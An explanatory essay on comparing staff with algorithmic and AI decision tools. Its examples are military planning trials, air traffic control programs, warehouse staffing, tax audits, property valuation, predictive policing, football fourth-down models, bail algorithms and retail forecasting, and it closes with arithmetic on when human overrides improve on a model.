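In May 2026, the Air Force chained three tools together. The first identified possible actions, the second matched weapons and other capabilities to them, and the third built the full plan. Captain Adam Sochia said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, and could now do five or six in that time. Some of this large gain may have come from the week's practice. Ohlund described faster decisions and more options but gave no figure for how many plans were valid, and said the data analysis was still going on.

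The battle managers in this trial also acted as expert evaluators, with the developers sitting directly behind them. Henley (2026) reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that they submitted more and better plans in the second week. This arrangement is good for improving software, but it is a poor way to evaluate it because the evaluators had helped shape the software they were judging.

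At a later DASH, software measured the runs with and without the companies' tools in real time, so everyone could see the effect. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* does not include the measurements. Ohlund wants future trials to use ambiguous problems that have no perfect answer. These would be more like real planning but harder to score. Any competent officer can check whether a plan has enough fuel, but two good officers may disagree about how much risk to take. Such trials will need several judges per plan, and it will matter even more that the judges don't know where each plan came from.

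### Programs sit a trainee's examination

British researchers have published much more about their scoring. Project Bluebird is a partnership between NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Carvell and colleagues used a simulator to recreate the exercises from the NATS basic course. Developers could run their programs on the training exercises as often as they liked, but the researchers kept the examination exercises hidden, as the college does with trainees.

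Instructors graded each program's three half-hour runs, and an assessor gave the final verdict on safety, controlling, planning, and coordination. Coordination means handing over each aircraft as agreed with the neighbouring sector. The researchers left out personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake. There is no fixed pass mark. Candidates seldom fail for small isolated errors but may fail for a repeated fault, and they have to satisfy the assessor on every skill to pass.

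| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Controlling | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Planning | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Coordination | Pass | Fail | Pass |

Falcon, the optimiser, passed coordination because its designers had made the agreed exit conditions a requirement of every plan. Hawk, which follows hand-written rules, failed to get three aircraft to their exit heights in January. One missed by so much that it affected two other sectors, and the assessor noted that Hawk had not tried to fix this by making the aircraft circle while it changed height. The assessor also felt that Hawk made short-term plans without always considering the bigger picture.

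Hawk's developers then changed its rules to detect conflicts earlier and move aircraft into good positions in advance. In August, every aircraft left at the agreed height. Hawk appears to have been retested on the same three exercises, so some of its improvement may not carry over to other exercises. But the developers could improve it this much in seven months because the assessor had explained what was wrong, which a score such as 48% or 97% would not have done.

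Hawk still failed on safety because it sometimes kept aircraft apart without ensuring that they would stay apart whatever the wind or the pilots did. Suppose an aircraft needs to climb through the height of another that will cross its path. A controller who clears the whole climb because the aircraft looks fast enough will usually keep the two apart, but stopping the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft until they have passed ensures separation.

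Counting losses of separation is a poor way to find this fault in a short test. Suppose a program's habits lead to a loss of separation in one conflict out of every 200, and each half-hour run contains 20 conflicts. There is a 74% chance that all three runs pass without one, yet a sector with 200 conflicts a day could expect one every day. An instructor who sees the program gamble on a climb can mark it down the first time, whether or not the gamble succeeds. The simulator built by Pepper and colleagues can make such gambles fail sometimes, because it gives programs a wind forecast but not the actual wind, and can delay a pilot's response.

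The instructors' grades are reasonably reliable. In the separate consistency check, instructors agreed about as well on the programs as on the human trainees, and agreement was far lower when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The average correlation between instructors was 0.59. By the Spearman–Brown formula for combining judges, this implies a correlation of about 0.91 between the average scores of two panels of seven. But in the examination itself, a single instructor graded each run, so any one grade is much less certain than a panel's would be. The assessor's review of all three reports makes up for some of this. The instructors also knew they were watching a program, because the researchers had told them which parts of the usual course to ignore.

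Project Bluebird compares programs with a standard, not directly with people. Carvell and colleagues mixed trainees' runs with programs' runs in the reliability check, but they report how consistently the instructors scored them, not which group scored higher. The college expects trainees to get mostly full marks, so a program that fails safety performs worse than a trainee who passes, and presumably much worse than a licensed controller. However, Hawk and Falcon were both prototypes, and other programs were already in development. Their grades show how good two designs were in 2025, and a stronger design could soon outperform them.

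### Replaying managers' decisions

In *Learning to Staff*, Amazon researchers Kujanpää, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied managers doing their ordinary jobs, running sorting systems that turn incoming products into packages for customers. A system has several lines, each with several stages, and items wait in buffers between the stages. If one stage has too few workers, the buffer before it fills up and the people upstream have nowhere to put their work. The manager can move workers to fix this, but each move takes time because the worker has to walk to another station and adjust to a different task. The move may also just shift the bottleneck elsewhere.

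The researchers trained programs on records of 31,366 shifts and tested them on 8,228 others. The simplest program learned to imitate the managers. Another did the same, then trained further on the most productive shifts. The most elaborate used offline reinforcement learning, a method that learns from recorded decisions without trying anything out in a working warehouse. It gives more weight to decisions that were followed by more output than would normally be expected in that situation. An extra term in the training keeps the program close to what managers did, because the records contain no evidence about moves that nobody has tried.

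Each program started from the recorded state of a real shift and ran the shift in a simulator. For comparison, the researchers replayed the manager's actual decisions in the simulator from the same state. The programs' average gains in output were as follows.

| Program | Gain over replayed managers |
|---|---|
| Imitates managers | +1.6% |
| Imitates managers, with further training on the best shifts | +2.1% |
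| Offline reinforcement learning | +2.4% |

A gain of 2.4% is worth a lot of money in a large warehouse, but Kujanpää and colleagues warn that it does not show that the programs would beat managers in reality. The simulation is imperfect, and the managers' replayed decisions can't adjust to its errors. Suppose a manager moved two people to packing at 10:15 because items were piling up there. If the simulated shift has gone slightly differently, packing may have almost nothing to do at 10:15. The replay still sends the two people, whereas the program responds to the simulated buffers and leaves them where they are, as a real manager would have. One of the two simulators was off by 15.8% on average in predicting total output, so such mismatches could easily occur.

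The first row of the table suggests how much this might matter. A program that only imitates managers came out 1.6% ahead of them. It may have done better for the reason Goldberg gave, that a copy of a judge leaves out the judge's inconsistency, or only because it could react to the simulator and the replayed managers could not. If the second explanation accounts for the whole 1.6%, learning which decisions worked best added only 0.8 points. The replay can't separate the two explanations, but having managers run some of the same shifts live in the simulator could.

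A replay also leaves out private information. A manager might move a worker who has a sore back, or keep a line open for a late delivery, and in the simulator either choice would look only like lost output. Kujanpää and colleagues accept that managers have information their programs lack, so they designed the programs to make suggestions that a manager can change or reject. They aimed to bring every site up to the level of the best ones, not to outdo the best managers.

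Replay is much better for comparing one program with another, since every program can react to the simulator. The three programs ranked in the same order in both simulators. Replay is also cheap, covers thousands of shifts and doesn't disrupt anyone's work.

The researchers also tested language models, using a different, hand-written simulator that predicted total output more accurately. The models received a written summary of the kind that managers use. In this simulator, making no moves gave 4.6% less output than replaying the managers' moves. A model given only instructions did 2.0% to 3.5% worse than the managers, depending on the method. It did even worse when shown worked examples, because it copied the particular moves in them. The model, Qwen2.5-32B, was far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might need much less help.

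A smaller model trained on managers' decisions performed within 0.5% of the managers. After further training on pairs of moves, with the simulator deciding which was better, it finished 0.6% ahead of them. That small lead is doubtful because the same simulator was used to evaluate the model. An earlier model, trained only on moves that increased output, recommended far too many moves because it had never learned that the best tactic is often to leave everyone where they are. Training on pairs of options corrected this. Any model that learns only from occasions when staff intervened could have the same problem.

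### Why the results differ

These studies tested staff under very different conditions. The software had its biggest lead in DASH-3, where staff faced unfamiliar problems and the winning company had prepared the data. Its lead was at most a few per cent in the warehouses, where managers did their normal work but the method of comparison put them at a disadvantage. The air traffic programs still fell short of the profession's standard when instructors assessed them.

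This pattern fits the idea that software has its greatest advantage when staff are far from their own specialty, but the tasks differed too much to prove it. Checking a plan for range, fuel and timing depends heavily on memory and arithmetic, at which computers excel, so software might beat battle managers by a wide margin even on the problems the managers know best.

The Air Force could find out by running a trial with experienced staff working in their own specialty, on the kinds of cases they regularly train for, with their normal systems and reference material. The organisers would choose the tool before the test, so that one tool's lucky result wasn't taken as typical of all the tools. They would give it data in the condition that units normally supply, and some of the data should be wrong. A commentary in War on the Rocks points out that the Nellis data were clean and carefully prepared,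 while a real enemy would use decoys and false signals.

Each crew would do some problems alone and others with the tool's recommendations. Half of the crews would start with the tool so that practice didn't favour either arrangement. The tool would also do every problem by itself. Experienced officers, without knowing who or what produced each plan, would then score only the plan to be carried out, not every option listed. A set of unfamiliar problems would show whether the gap in scores depends on familiarity.

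The number of cases needed depends on the size of the gap. If staff were right 80% of the time and the tool 85%, with the same pattern of shared mistakes as in the thousand invented cases, about 780 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the DASH-2 rate of about 20 problems an hour, that is roughly 40 hours of simulation. A gap as wide as the one in DASH-3 would be obvious within a few dozen problems.

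If the gap almost disappeared on familiar problems, the Air Force would have good reason to use the tools mainly when staff have to work outside their specialty. If the gap stayed wide, the Air Force would need evidence that staff changes improve the tools' plans.

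## Staff and models compared by results in the field

Simulated contests let researchers control the problem. Field comparisons use cruder measures, such as tax recovered, crimes recorded or games won, but these are closer to what people care about. Senegal's tax authority has taken part in two of the best field comparisons. Its inspectors did better than a formula in one, but its officials did much worse than a formula in the other.

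### Inspectors against a risk score

Until 2018, tax inspectors in Senegal chose every firm they audited. They had rules of thumb, such as skipping firms with low sales or a recent audit, but no formula. *How to target enforcement at scale* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which a risk score determined about half of the audit programme.

In a full audit, a team of inspectors goes through a firm's books on site, sometimes for months. Each tax unit chose half of its full audits, and the rest were chosen by score. In a desk audit, a single inspector checks the firm's returns from the office. Each inspector chose 45% of their desk audits, another 45% were chosen by score, and the researchers picked the other 10% at random.

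The score combined two kinds of warning sign. One was a conflict between a firm's tax return and what others reported about it, such as a firm declaring fewer sales than the government paid it for. The other was a figure far out of line with those of similar firms. The researchers ranked firms within comparable groups to produce the score. They decided against machine learning because they wanted a formula that inspectors could understand, and because they had few past audit results to train a model on.

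In the latest results, from Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues (2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*), inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the score had chosen. Those audits found 47% less evasion, were less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

The 47% figure calls for some caution because the estimate has changed a lot. A year earlier, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) put the shortfall at 89%. In 2022 the team found no clear difference in the payments resulting from the two kinds of audit, and in a 2024 abstract Brockmeyer reported that both detected similar amounts of evasion and that the score's audits were faster and needed fewer people. The researchers' revised abstract gives no reason for the latest change. This is a guess, but a few large firms probably owe much of the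 money, so handling a few extreme cases differently could shift the average this far. World Bank analysts have rerun the code successfully, but the tax records are confidential, so outsiders can't easily investigate. In every version, though, inspectors were more likely to carry out the audits they had chosen themselves.

That reluctance could explain part of the gap. If inspectors carried out 60 of every 100 audits they chose and 43 of every 100 the score chose, the score's list would yield 28% less evasion even if each completed audit found just as much. Inspectors may also have worked harder on their own cases. The researchers could not reward equal effort, because the law doesn't allow changes to inspectors' financial incentives. But inspectors may have had good reasons to drop some cases, for instance if they knew there was nothing left to collect from a firm.

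The score also ranked firms by how suspicious they looked within their group, not by how much they might owe. A small shop that hides half its sales may owe less than a large company that hides 2%. The firms that inspectors chose reported 50% to 80% more revenue on average than those the score chose. Weighting the score by firm size might have closed some of the gap between the score and the inspectors without any machine learning.

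Inspectors seem to have paid little attention to the score's warning signs. In early results for 779 desk audits from the research programme EDI (2018), the average risk score was 95 for firms selected using the score, 33 for firms selected by inspectors and 25 for firms selected at random. Only 33 firms were on both the inspectors' list and the score's. If inspectors still found more evasion, then probably either they were using information that the score lacked or the warning signs were poor predictors of what an audit can prove.

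Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) later estimated in *README* that a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, would have raised detected evasion only moderately. They attribute the modest gain to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. In the paper's 2022 version, only about 28% of taxpayers had any third-party records, such as customs data. The score was more likely than inspectors to uncover evasion among firms with such records, and less likely among other firms.

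Better data may change the result. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used the tax returns and audits of all Italy's sole traders to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones chosen by their model would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. They calculated this from past audits, and no inspector had to carry out the model's choices, so the difficulty with the Senegalese score did not arise.

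### A formula for valuing homes

Senegal's property tax depends on what a home would rent for in a year. Most leases are informal, so the government has no reliable list of rents. During a property census in Dakar, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026), in *Discretion versus algorithms*, randomly assigned 94 neighbourhoods to one of two methods. In half of them, officials visited each property, asked about the rent if they could, and decided the property's value. In the other half, they recorded 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of fence, and a formula calculated the value from these.

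The researchers also tested a simpler formula that needed nothing from the officials and used only the neighbourhood, the ground area in satellite images and the number of floors. They hired licensed assessors, who charge ten times an official's daily pay, to value 2,289 of the same properties so that all three methods could be judged against those valuations. The 18-feature formula reduced the average error by 45% compared with the officials' judgement, and the simpler formula reduced it by 56%.

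The table gives the typical tax rate each method produced, as a share of the assessors' value. The last column measures how far rates typically differed from the median, so a lower figure means similar homes got more similar bills.

| Method | Cheapest fifth of homes | Most expensive fifth | Spread of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the law intends | 4.4% | 8.6% | |
| Officials' judgement | 3.8% | 1.7% | 143% |
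| Formula with 18 features | 6.7% | 5.2% | 60% |
| Formula without officials | 5.4% | 6.6% | 46% |

Under the officials' values, owners of the cheapest homes paid more than twice the rate of owners of the most expensive ones. A bill also depended heavily on which official visited. Differences between officials accounted for 34% of the variation in errors when they set the values, and 9% when they only recorded features for the formula.

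The officials most likely undervalued expensive homes because they did not know what such homes cost, rather than because they were bribed. When the researchers showed them a photograph of an expensive home, officials on average put its value at 31% of the true figure, even though they had nothing to gain from a low answer. They also undervalued expensive homes whether or not they had met the owner. The officials were temporary employees with four days' training, and those who rented paid rents in the bottom 5% of the market. Neither a fact sheet on property values nor experience on the job improved their answers. This is unsurprising by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, because nobody told the officials how far off they were.

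Officials were not much better at recording cues. The 18 features made the formula slightly more accurate when assessors recorded them carefully, but less accurate when officials recorded them, partly because officials confused the six types of cladding. Dawes's advice to have people supply the facts and a formula combine them works only if people can recognise the facts.

Officials had one advantage, which was that they were less prone to overvaluing the cheapest homes. They typically valued the cheapest fifth at 83% of the assessors' figure, while both formulas put them at over 120%. A government that particularly wants to avoid overtaxing poor owners could keep officials for these homes and use the formula for the rest, but it would have to guess which homes are in the cheapest fifth before anyone visits.

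The comparison favours the formulas in one respect, because they were built using values from the same assessors who supplied the correct answers. To address this, Knebelmann and colleagues tested the formulas on properties that had not been used to build them, and the results barely changed. Formulas built from owners' and tenants' reports of rents and values were much less precise but still had a smaller median error than the officials. Owners also paid 15% more tax in total where the simpler formula set the bills, though higher bills might raise more money even if they were inaccurate.

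### Why inspectors won and officials lost

Knebelmann and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the audit trial, point out that the inspectors were highly skilled and that nobody could supply the risk score with advance data on which firms were evading tax. The property formula was fitted to 4,916 expert valuations, whereas the risk score was a set of sensible warning signs that had not been fitted to results.

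The facts available also differed. Neighbourhood and size explain most of a home's value, and owners can't hide their houses from satellite images. A firm that evades tax, however, tries to keep the relevant facts out of the records. Inspectors can make up for some of what is missing with private information, while the property officials had little to add.

The formula for homes also needed no cooperation from staff, since its value went straight onto the bill. The risk score could only recommend firms, and the staff it was being compared with decided whether to audit those firms and how thoroughly. In that sense, only the property trial tested a model acting alone.

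### Police analysts and crime forecasts

In the early 2010s, police forces began trying software that forecast where crimes would happen. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) tested one such model against the analysts who normally did this work in Los Angeles and in Kent, England. For a given police shift, the analyst and the model each marked twenty 150-metre-wide squares on a map as likely places for crime. In Los Angeles, officers received one of the two maps each day, chosen at random. The maps looked alike, and officers didn't know there were two sources.

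The model came from the study of earthquakes, where one shock makes others nearby more likely for a while. It gave each square a crime rate:

λ = μ + Σ θωe^(−ωt)

Here μ is the square's usual rate over the past year. Each past crime in the square adds an amount that shrinks as t, the time since that crime, grows. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime leads to, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

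Suppose θ is 0.1, ω is 0.1 per day, and a square with a usual rate of 0.02 crimes a day had a burglary yesterday. The burglary adds about 0.009, for a total of 0.029. A square with a usual rate of 0.05 and no recent crime still ranks higher. After ten days, the burglary adds less than 0.004.

The researchers compared the maps by testing each one on shifts when officers did not have it, so that patrols could not prevent the crimes it forecast. The table shows the share of crimes of the chosen types that fell inside the squares.

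| Area | Analyst | Model | Squares chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maidstone, Kent | 6.8% | 9.8% | 0.1% |
| Sevenoaks, Kent | 4.0% | 6.8% | 0.1% |
| Southwest Los Angeles | 2.1% | 4.7% | 1.0% |

The analysts predicted crime much better than chance, but the model predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as they did. Analysts spent between an hour and a half and four hours a day on their maps, which were not statistically better than a map of the squares with the most crimes in the past seven days. In Southwest Los Angeles, the analyst repeated only 27% of squares the next day, while the model repeated 97%. The analyst there chose squares based on the latest crimes, while the model gave more weight to places that had crime all year. Much of the model's advantage may therefore have come from using long-term crime patterns, which a simple count of last year's crimes would also reflect.

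It is harder to say whether better forecasts reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues report that crime fell 7.4% with the model's maps, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site, gives that figure as the fall for every 1,000 minutes of patrol. The fall with the analysts' maps was less than half as large and not statistically significant. The draw decided whose map officers used, but they patrolled the squares when they had time. They probably had more time on quiet days, so some of the link between patrols and low crime could come from low crime allowing more patrols. That should affect days with either map, so it doesn't easily explain why the model's maps did better.

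The researchers were not neutral either. They included officers from both police forces. Architecture of Surveillance's activist page *Predpol* lists five of the academics on the team as developers of PredPol, the commercial product that grew out of this work.

PredPol spread to dozens of American cities and then fell out of favour. The Los Angeles police department's inspector general had difficulty isolating the software's effect, according to Tech Policy Press' *Politicians move to limit predictive policing after years of controversial failures*. The department dropped it during the coronavirus pandemic. The Next Web's *LAPD ditches predictive policing program accused of racial bias* reported that the police chief blamed the cost, but campaigners who had accused the software of racial bias credited their protests.

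The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) checked 23,631 of Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100, or under 0.5%, matched a reported crime. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. A rival, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the crime forecasting code. SoundThinking has continued to sell its own location-based forecasting software, according to a law journal article by Momi.

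The Plainfield figure is not directly comparable to the trial's results, which sound far better. Mohler and colleagues counted the share of crimes that fell inside marked squares, while The Markup counted the share of marked squares that contained a crime. In Southwest Los Angeles, the model marked about 4,700 squares over 117 days, and 46 crimes fell inside them. About 1% of its squares therefore contained a crime, compared with about 0.4% of the analyst's. The Plainfield figure shows how rarely any such forecast comes true, but not that an analyst would have done better. The forecasts also could not have helped much in Plainfield, since officials there said they never used them to direct patrols.

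Low success rates matter because sending police to a place can do harm. A model can therefore place squares more accurately than an analyst and still be a bad way to decide where officers go. David Weisburd, a criminologist who had reviewed an early paper by two of the company's founders, told The Markup that "bad things could happen there" when police go where no crime would have occurred. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo had found that the forecasts fell disproportionately on low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

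### Fourth down

American football has the most public argument between staff and models. A team gets four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. If the first three fail, the coach has to pick a tactic for the fourth. The team can go for it, which means trying to gain the remaining yards. It can also punt, which means kicking the ball away so that the opponents start further back, or try a field goal, a kick worth three points. If it goes for it and fails, the opponents take over where the ball is.

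A model compares these tactics by estimating each one's win probability, the team's chance of winning the game if it uses that tactic. Suppose the team has a 55% chance of gaining the yards, and would win 60% of the time if it succeeded and 40% of the time if it failed. Going for it has a win probability of 0.55 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.40, or 0.51. If punting has a win probability of 0.49, the team should go for it. If the chance of gaining the yards were 45%, both tactics would have a win probability of 0.49, and the choice would make no difference.

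Analysts have told coaches for about two decades that they kick too often on fourth down, and coaches' decisions have moved closer to what the models recommend. Teams went for it about 17 times each in the 2015 season and about 31 times each in 2025. The season is now one game longer, but attempts per game still rose by about 70%.

Nobody has shown by results that staff are learning from a model that chooses better than they do, because the people who say that coaches choose badly usually measure the mistakes with the model itself. If a coach punts in the example, an analyst will say that the punt lowered the team's chance of winning by two percentage points. That number is the difference between two of the model's own estimates, so a coach who copies the model will always be scored as making no mistakes, even if the model is wrong.

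Brill, Yurko and Wyner (2025), in *Analytics, have some humility*, examined how far such estimates can be trusted. Their data cover 229,635 first-down plays from 2006 to 2021, but these come from only 4,101 games. The first-down plays in each game, about 56 on average, all share one win or loss, so the model has far less to learn from than the number of plays suggests.

Brill and colleagues measured the uncertainty in fourth-down recommendations by bootstrapping, which means making many copies of the data, each randomly leaving out some of it and repeating other parts, and refitting the model to each copy. If nearly all the refitted models recommend going for it, the advice is solid. If they split, there isn't enough data to tell which choice is better. They found that far fewer fourth-down choices are obvious than analysts had claimed, and that the uncertainty is much greater than analysts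 express in popular sports media.

In the worked example, lowering the team's chance of winning after a failed attempt from 40% to 35% is enough to make going for it slightly worse than punting. Ben Baldwin, whose automated account posts fourth-down advice during games, called one choice in a 2023 game "strong" because the model gave it an advantage of 3.6 percentage points. When Brill and colleagues tested win probability models on games not used to train them, Baldwin's had a prediction error of 0.476 and their own 0.440, on a scale where always guessing 50% scores 0.693. Two respectable models can therefore give noticeably different estimates for the same position, and a coach who follows one may be going against the other.

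The records are also biased, because coaches presumably went for it when they liked their chances. Past success rates may therefore overstate how well the tactic would work in situations where coaches usually kicked. The models also rely on simplifying assumptions. Brill and colleagues, for example, assume that the opponents start from the standard position after a field goal, because most kickoffs used to end that way, and they note that a new kickoff rule will change this.

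If the evidence is too weak to show that going for it is better in a close case, it is also too weak to show that coaches were right to kick. Their old habits had no better evidence behind them. The models' advice deserves the most weight when the estimated advantage is large and the refitted models agree.

### What would settle each dispute

In Senegal, the tax authority could give the selected firms to inspectors who don't know whether a colleague or the score selected them, and require the inspectors to finish every audit. It could also audit more firms at random. This would show how much evasion exists among firms that neither inspectors nor the score would pick, and give a model correct answers to learn from. The score should predict how much money an audit will recover, since the trial measures that.

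For property, actual rents would be a better test than assessors' opinions. The tax authority could collect verified leases for a sample of homes in every price range, then test the formula, the assessors and the officials against them. If the formula were nearly as accurate as the assessors, there would be little reason to pay for expert visits. So far, the trial shows only that a formula built on experts' values beats non-experts.

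A new police trial would need evaluators with no stake in the software. It should include a third map, showing the squares with the most crime over the past year, to test whether the model adds anything to a simple count. The trial would have to be long, because Southwest Los Angeles recorded about eight of the chosen crimes a day. If one kind of map led to 7% less crime than another, that division would need about a year's worth of days with each map for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Police would also have to record what happened to the people they stopped.

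Football results alone will probably never show which tactic is better when the two are nearly equal. Telling a 51% chance of winning from a 49% one takes about 9,800 games with each tactic. Even if every game contained one such choice, that would be about 72 seasons. But some parts of the calculation are easier to check. Coaches now go for it in many situations where they used to kick, so new records cover cases that the old ones lacked. If teams gain the yards as often as the models predicted in those situations, the models will have passed a test that does not depend on their own estimates of the chance of winning.

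## Whether staff improve on a model when they overrule it

A football coach overrules a model by punting when it recommends going for it, and a tax inspector does so by dropping a firm selected by a risk score. Staff who are less accurate than a model overall can still improve on it if they overrule it in the right cases.

### How often an override has to be right

In the thousand invented cases, the model alone is right 850 times. With two options and equal stakes, each override either corrects an error or introduces one, so overrides improve on that total only if staff are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the model.

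| What staff do | Good overrides | Bad overrides | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrule the model | 0 | 0 | 850 |
| Overrule it in all 250 disagreements | 100 | 150 | 800 |
| Overrule it in 80 and are right in 40 | 40 | 40 | 850 |
| Overrule it in 80 and are right in 60 | 60 | 20 | 890 |

Staff who always keep their own answer end up with 800, the same as without the model. To reach 890, they have to accept the model's answer in 170 cases where they thought it was wrong.

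Overrides improve on the model if staff are right more often than the model in the cases they overrule. With more than two options, this can happen even if staff are right less than half the time, because the model and the staff can choose differently and both be wrong. Suppose staff overrule the model in 100 cases and are right in 40, and the model would have been right in 30. The overrides add 10 correct answers.

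The share of overrides that staff must get right to break even depends on the stakes. If a good override gains G and a bad one loses L, that share is L / (L + G). Staff who are right in 60 of 80 overrides, or 75%, do more good than harm only if a bad override loses less than three times what a good one gains.

The threshold also depends on whether staff are being more or less cautious than the model. Suppose a model recommends clearing an aircraft to climb through another's height, and the controller would rather stop the climb 1,000 feet below. If a needless stop does 1 unit of harm and letting the two aircraft come too close does 99, stopping the climb is the better choice as long as the controller is right more than once in 100 times. But if the model recommends the stop and the controller wants to clear the whole climb, the controller has to be right more than 99 times in 100. An employer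 could reasonably let staff overrule the model freely when they want to be more cautious, and set a much higher standard when they want to be less cautious.

### Bail judges and their algorithm

Applying this arithmetic to real staff requires knowing how the rejected recommendations would have turned out. That is hard to find out in courts, because a defendant in jail can't miss a court date or commit a new crime outside. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) gets around this problem. It covers 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States, from October 2016 to March 2020.

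The city's algorithm gives points for facts such as age, past convictions and pending charges, then converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest. It recommends detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new arrests. Judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining. The law there lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested again before trial, so the researchers could compare judges and the algorithm on the same aim.

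A judge who releases fewer people may see less misconduct without being any better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that group with the 80% to whom the algorithm gave the lowest scores. A judge who was stricter than the algorithm but ranked defendants in the same order would match it exactly.

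Some of that 80% had gone to jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved if released. But defendants came before whichever judge was on shift, which was close to random, so the judges saw similar people. Some judges released nearly all of them. For defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate misconduct if everyone in the group had gone free. They repeated this for a range of scores to cover all the judges' release rates.

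Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate among the people they released was 2.4 percentage points higher than among those the algorithm would have released. The researchers estimate that following the algorithm would have prevented about 300 cases of misconduct a year, and that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

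The finding about random choice is much less certain than the other, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6. Both findings depend on extending the lines correctly, although other ways of drawing them gave similar results. The judges might also have cared more about violent crime than missed court dates, but about the same share did worse when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. In every group of defendants the researchers examined, divided by race, age, education and seriousness of charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues kept the 90% figure in the version that the *Review of Economic Studies* accepted.

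### What the better judges did differently

The other 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. The estimates for individual judges are too uncertain to identify them exactly, so Angelova and colleagues classed a judge as "high-skill" if the estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90%. That definition is generous, and the group must include some judges who were probably no better than the algorithm. Even so, misconduct among the people this group released was on average 1.5 points lower than under the algorithm, while for the other judges it was 3.5 points higher.

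Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and at the same levels of risk, and they gave similar weight to the facts it uses. The difference between them seems to come from private information. The researchers modeled each group's decisions using the facts the algorithm had, much as Goldberg did with his psychologists. The weaker judges did worse than the model of their own decisions, as most of Goldberg's psychologists had. The better judges outperformed theirs, so whatever they added to the recorded facts improved their decisions.

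Most of this information was on paper. Judges usually decided before the hearing, from a report that also described the charges in detail, recorded whether the defendant was homeless or had a telephone, and sometimes noted signs of mental illness. The weaker judges were less willing than the better ones to release people who had no telephone or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey, the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, drug use and money.

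The weaker judges also overreacted to news. After a defendant who was free before trial was arrested for murder or another violent crime, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Such an arrest is almost no help in judging the next defendant, and a different judge had usually released the person arrested.

The better judges set money bail less often and were more likely to order supervision, treatment for drugs or alcohol, or no contact with the victim. These conditions may have changed how people behaved after release, so the judges may have been choosing better tactics as well as predicting more accurately. The study can't fully separate the two. The difference matters to a court that wants to copy these judges, because it could add the facts they used for prediction to its algorithm, but an algorithm that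 only recommends release or detention can't order treatment.

Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not clearly predict which judges would be in the better group. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in it, but with so few judges that could partly be chance.

### Merchants and the shelves

Shops can measure overrides more directly, because they can let staff overrule the model on some products and not on others. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such a test at a car parts retailer. The merchants, who manage the range of products, lowered profitability by 5.77% when they could override the software. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lost more on mature and declining ones. The software has little sales history to learn from for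 a growing product, so a merchant who knows the trade may know more.

A later experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, found that merchants at a chain of car-parts shops raised profits by 4.92% when they changed the sales forecast that an algorithm used to work out what to stock.

In their appendix, Kesavan and colleagues derive when such a change improves a forecast. Call the algorithm's error e and the merchant's adjustment a, so that the error after the adjustment is e + a. Its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is:

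var(e + a) = var(e) + var(a) + 2·cov(e, a)

Merchants' adjustments add their own variance, var(a), to the forecast errors. They reduce the overall variance only if they offset the algorithm's errors strongly enough that cov(e, a) is below −½·var(a). For a single product, an adjustment helps if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the error. If the forecast is 10 units too high, cutting it by less than 20 improves it, but cutting it by 25 makes it worse. A merchant with real private information can therefore still make a forecast worse by overreacting to it.

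The merchants passed this test. Their adjustments added 2,361 to the variance and removed 4,130, a net improvement of 1,768. Forecasts improved most for growing products, on which merchants had also done well in the earlier experiment. Average squared error fell by about 60% on these products and barely changed on established ones.

Of the 17,476 products in the experiment, the fifth that had earned the most in the previous year accounted for 97% of the extra profit. The merchants' changes reduced profits in three of the ten earnings bands, all in the lower half. If the merchants had reviewed only the top fifth and left the rest to the algorithm, the chain would have kept nearly all of the gain with a fifth of the reviewing.

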